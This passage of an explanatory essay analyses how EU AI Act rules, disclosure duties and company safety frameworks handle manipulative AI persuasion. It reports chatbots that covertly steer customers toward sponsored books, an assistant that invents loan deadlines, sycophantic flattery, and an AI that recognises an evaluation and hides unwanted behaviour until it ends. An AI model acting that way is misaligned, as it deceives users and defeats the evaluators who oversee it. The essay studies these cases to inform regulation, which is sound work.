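For a complaint about hidden influence to reach a regulator, someone has to notice the steering, think it was wrong and take the trouble to report it. The bookshop results show how many cases are lost at the first step. Suppose three versions of the shop each have 100,000 customers, and that one in a hundred of the people who see bias complains:

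| Chatbot | Customers who choose a sponsored book | Customers who see bias | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26,800 | about 10,000 | 100 |
| Persuading, told to hide its intent | 40,700 | 14,600 | 146 |
| Persuading, not told to hide it | 61,200 | 22,300 | 223 |

The secretive chatbot leads 13,900 more people to choose a sponsored book than the neutral one does, but it generates only 46 more complaints. People would have made about two-thirds of the complaints about it even if it had been neutral, since some people also see bias in the neutral chatbot.

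Complaints can even point to the wrong product, as they would have done with the validating and challenging chatbots in the gun control experiment.

The Act partly allows for this problem. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, whether or not the AI affected them. A consumer group could therefore submit the results of a trial without having to find a customer who felt manipulated.

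Consent has a different weakness, which is that people can agree to be influenced while underestimating the effect. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques, which it doesn't consider manipulative if the app is open about them and users freely agree. But the Commission also says that an informed decision requires understanding how the AI may affect one's behaviour, which people are bad at judging. Someone might accept personalised sales advice because they expect it to work only on other customers. If they never notice its effect on them, they have no reason to withdraw their consent later.

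A company could tell people the measured effect, for example that its assistant raises sponsored purchases from 27% to 61%. This would be much more informative than a general notice about personalisation. But because of the bias blind spot, many people would probably believe the figure and still assume it applied only to others.

Disclosure under Article 50(1) fails for a simpler reason. The notice mostly tells users that they are talking to an AI, and doesn't have to reveal what position the chatbot has been instructed to defend. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must make clear that a chatbot isn't human, unless this is obvious. One prominent notice before the first conversation will usually be enough, though riskier uses such as financial advice and AI companions are likely to need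 reminders.

The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says that the disclosure duties reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. That is plausible for a bot that passes itself off as a person. But a label had no meaningful effect in the British experiment described earlier, where people already knew they were talking to an AI.

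The duty is stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating or making purchases. The Commission expects them to disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI. This could give people a reason to doubt an agent's motives, but none of the experiments on warnings described earlier tested a notice that named only the AI's client.

Some influential systems need no notice under Article 50(1). The Commission excludes text auto-completion, for example, because it doesn't count as direct interaction. Yet biased writing suggestions changed writers' views in the experiments described earlier.

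A system can follow the disclosure rules and still be unlawful. The European Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice, but it also treats visible labels as a way to reduce the risk. If a company relies on a label as a safeguard, a regulator should ask for a trial of the product with and without the label.

### What evidence a regulator would need

Complaints are better evidence of harm than of its cause. People may not know why they took out a bad loan, but they do know that they can't repay it. Their reports can tell a regulator where to look. To find out whether the AI was responsible, the regulator needs other evidence:

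| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a technique changes decisions, and by how much | Whether the company intended this, or which individuals the AI influenced |
| Conversation logs | What the AI wrote to real users, and how often it used a tactic | What those users would have decided otherwise |
| System instructions | What the company told the AI to do | Whether it worked, or what else the AI learned in training |

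The choice of comparison group matters as much in a legal case as in research. Suppose a regulator investigates an assistant that invents deadlines to sell an expensive loan. The regulator runs a realistic simulation, since steering people into bad loans in real life would be unethical, and assigns 2,000 people to each of three groups. With no assistant, 10% of people choose the loan, compared with 16% with an assistant that doesn't invent deadlines and 24% with one that does.

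effect of the whole assistant = 24 − 10 = 14 points

effect of the invented deadlines = 24 − 16 = 8 points (95% interval 5.5 to 10.5)

Article 5 is about the effect of the technique, so 8 points is the relevant figure. That effect can differ widely from the AI's overall effect, as in Google DeepMind's policy conversations, where telling the AI to manipulate people added almost nothing to its effect on what they did.

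A group result suits the Commission's test of the average person, but it doesn't prove any individual's case. If the invented deadlines deterred nobody, 16 of every 24 people who chose the loan would have chosen it without them, so any particular borrower would more likely than not have done the same.

The Act leaves room for such research by exempting AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product goes on the market. The testing exemption doesn't cover real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to try a harmful tactic on its customers.

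Logs are a useful check on a trial, because an AI may behave differently when someone is testing it. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that recognises an evaluation and stops its unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ends. If a tactic is common in ordinary conversations but absent from the trial, the trial has tested the wrong behaviour. Logs can also show tactics that customers easily miss, such as the bookshop chatbot playing down unsponsored books.

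EU officials already encourage companies to use this kind of evidence. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's AI Office told signatories of the Code of Practice in July that analysing how people use a model can be part of monitoring after release.

System instructions, the text a company gives a model before a conversation starts, are the most direct evidence of what the company intended. They matter because the ban covers techniques intended to distort behaviour as well as those that actually do. But harmless instructions don't prove that the company complied, since training can produce manipulative behaviour nobody requested.

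### The Code of Practice and company thresholds

Developers of the most capable models can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition gives particular weight to multi-turn conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

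This definition includes beliefs, so it covers large-scale political persuasion more easily than Article 5 does. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with three other risks, and keep reducing it until it is acceptable.

Each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the Code sets no fixed limit on how many points a model may move opinion. It is more specific about evidence. Evaluations should have large enough samples, control for other explanations and be reproducible, and companies should document how the test differs from real use. User ratings and testers' impressions would be unlikely to meet that standard as evidence of influence.

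Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework uses *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

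Evidence of a large, consistent effect on both beliefs and behaviour would therefore trigger action, and the company runs randomised experiments to look for it. But the definition does not quantify "substantially". Even a number would mean little without a stated comparison group, as the health results in those experiments showed. King describes the level as exploratory, which may explain the lack of precision.

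The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation under misuse. It may therefore not cover a chatbot that flatters its users without instructions to do so, because nobody is misusing it. The EU ban doesn't have this gap because it applies whether or not a person intended the manipulation, though it still requires significant harm.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its stated reason was that the framework covers only severe harms that meet a specific definition, and that persuasion doesn't fit.

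Before OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, it had said it wouldn't release a model with more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), so a high enough persuasion score could have stopped a release. Under the new framework, no measured effect on people's beliefs triggers a safeguard. The other measures apply when the model or a customer breaks a rule, and a model can persuade many people without breaking one.

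There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision. Most measured effects are far from catastrophic, many fade within weeks, and the eight-week covert campaign barely changed opinions. The old framework's "critical" level also required a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and no experiment has found a model close to that ability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagrees with the removal. He accepts that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, but thinks OpenAI is still responsible too. A lower threshold would have been more useful than none, because it would have given the company a reason to keep measuring persuasion. Nine days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, which such measurements might have caught.

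A company that signs the Code of Practice has to assess harmful manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

### Whether fear for other people leads to too many rules

The third-person effect can make people too worried as well as too confident, as it may have done with the officers in Davison's wartime story. The same could happen with AI if, for example, a chatbot moves opinions by 3 points on average but people expect it to move their own by 1 point and everyone else's by 8. They might then see no need to act because they underestimate the effect on themselves, or want strict rules because they overestimate the effect on others.

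Rules based on such fears can also be paternalistic. Someone who wants to ban political chatbots to protect gullible voters, but doesn't think they need protection themselves, is deciding what other adults may hear. They may also underrate what people would lose from the ban because they don't expect to miss much themselves.

Expert alarm isn't necessarily a better guide. Experts overestimated the effects of mask-wearing messages, and researchers overestimated the reach of their eight-week chatbot campaign. An official who has to imagine how an average person would respond to a manipulative AI could make the same mistake.

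This is a good argument against relying on fear, but it has limits. People don't always overrate the effect on others, since Douglas and Sutton's students judged it about right. The Swiss and Taiwanese surveys also showed that the third-person effect explains only part of the support for regulation. A rule can be sensible even if some of its supporters think other people are gullible.

The argument is also weaker against the EU's current ban than against broader proposals to restrict AI persuasion. The ban requires significant harm and exempts lawful persuasion, and the European Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. If anything, the experiments suggest that the ban misses a lot of hidden influence.

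Measuring an AI's influence can settle some of this dispute by showing how much it persuades people, who is most affected and how long the change lasts. Measurements can also show whether a milder rule would work. If revealing a chatbot's instructions halves its influence, for example, legislators have an alternative to banning it. Measurements can also reveal a rule's side effects, as when warnings about political bias made people less willing to accept accurate corrections on economics.

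Trials can't determine how much influence adults should be free to accept, or whether a hidden attempt to persuade is wrong even when it fails. Two people could agree that a chatbot moves voters by 3 points and still disagree about restricting it. One might worry that 3 points could decide a close election, while the other might reply that campaign advertisements do the same and are legal. A trial can test whether advertisements have as large an effect. Chen and colleagues' chatbots, for instance, raised support for a policy by 6.8 percentage points more than a real campaign video did, but whether that difference justifies a restriction is a political question.
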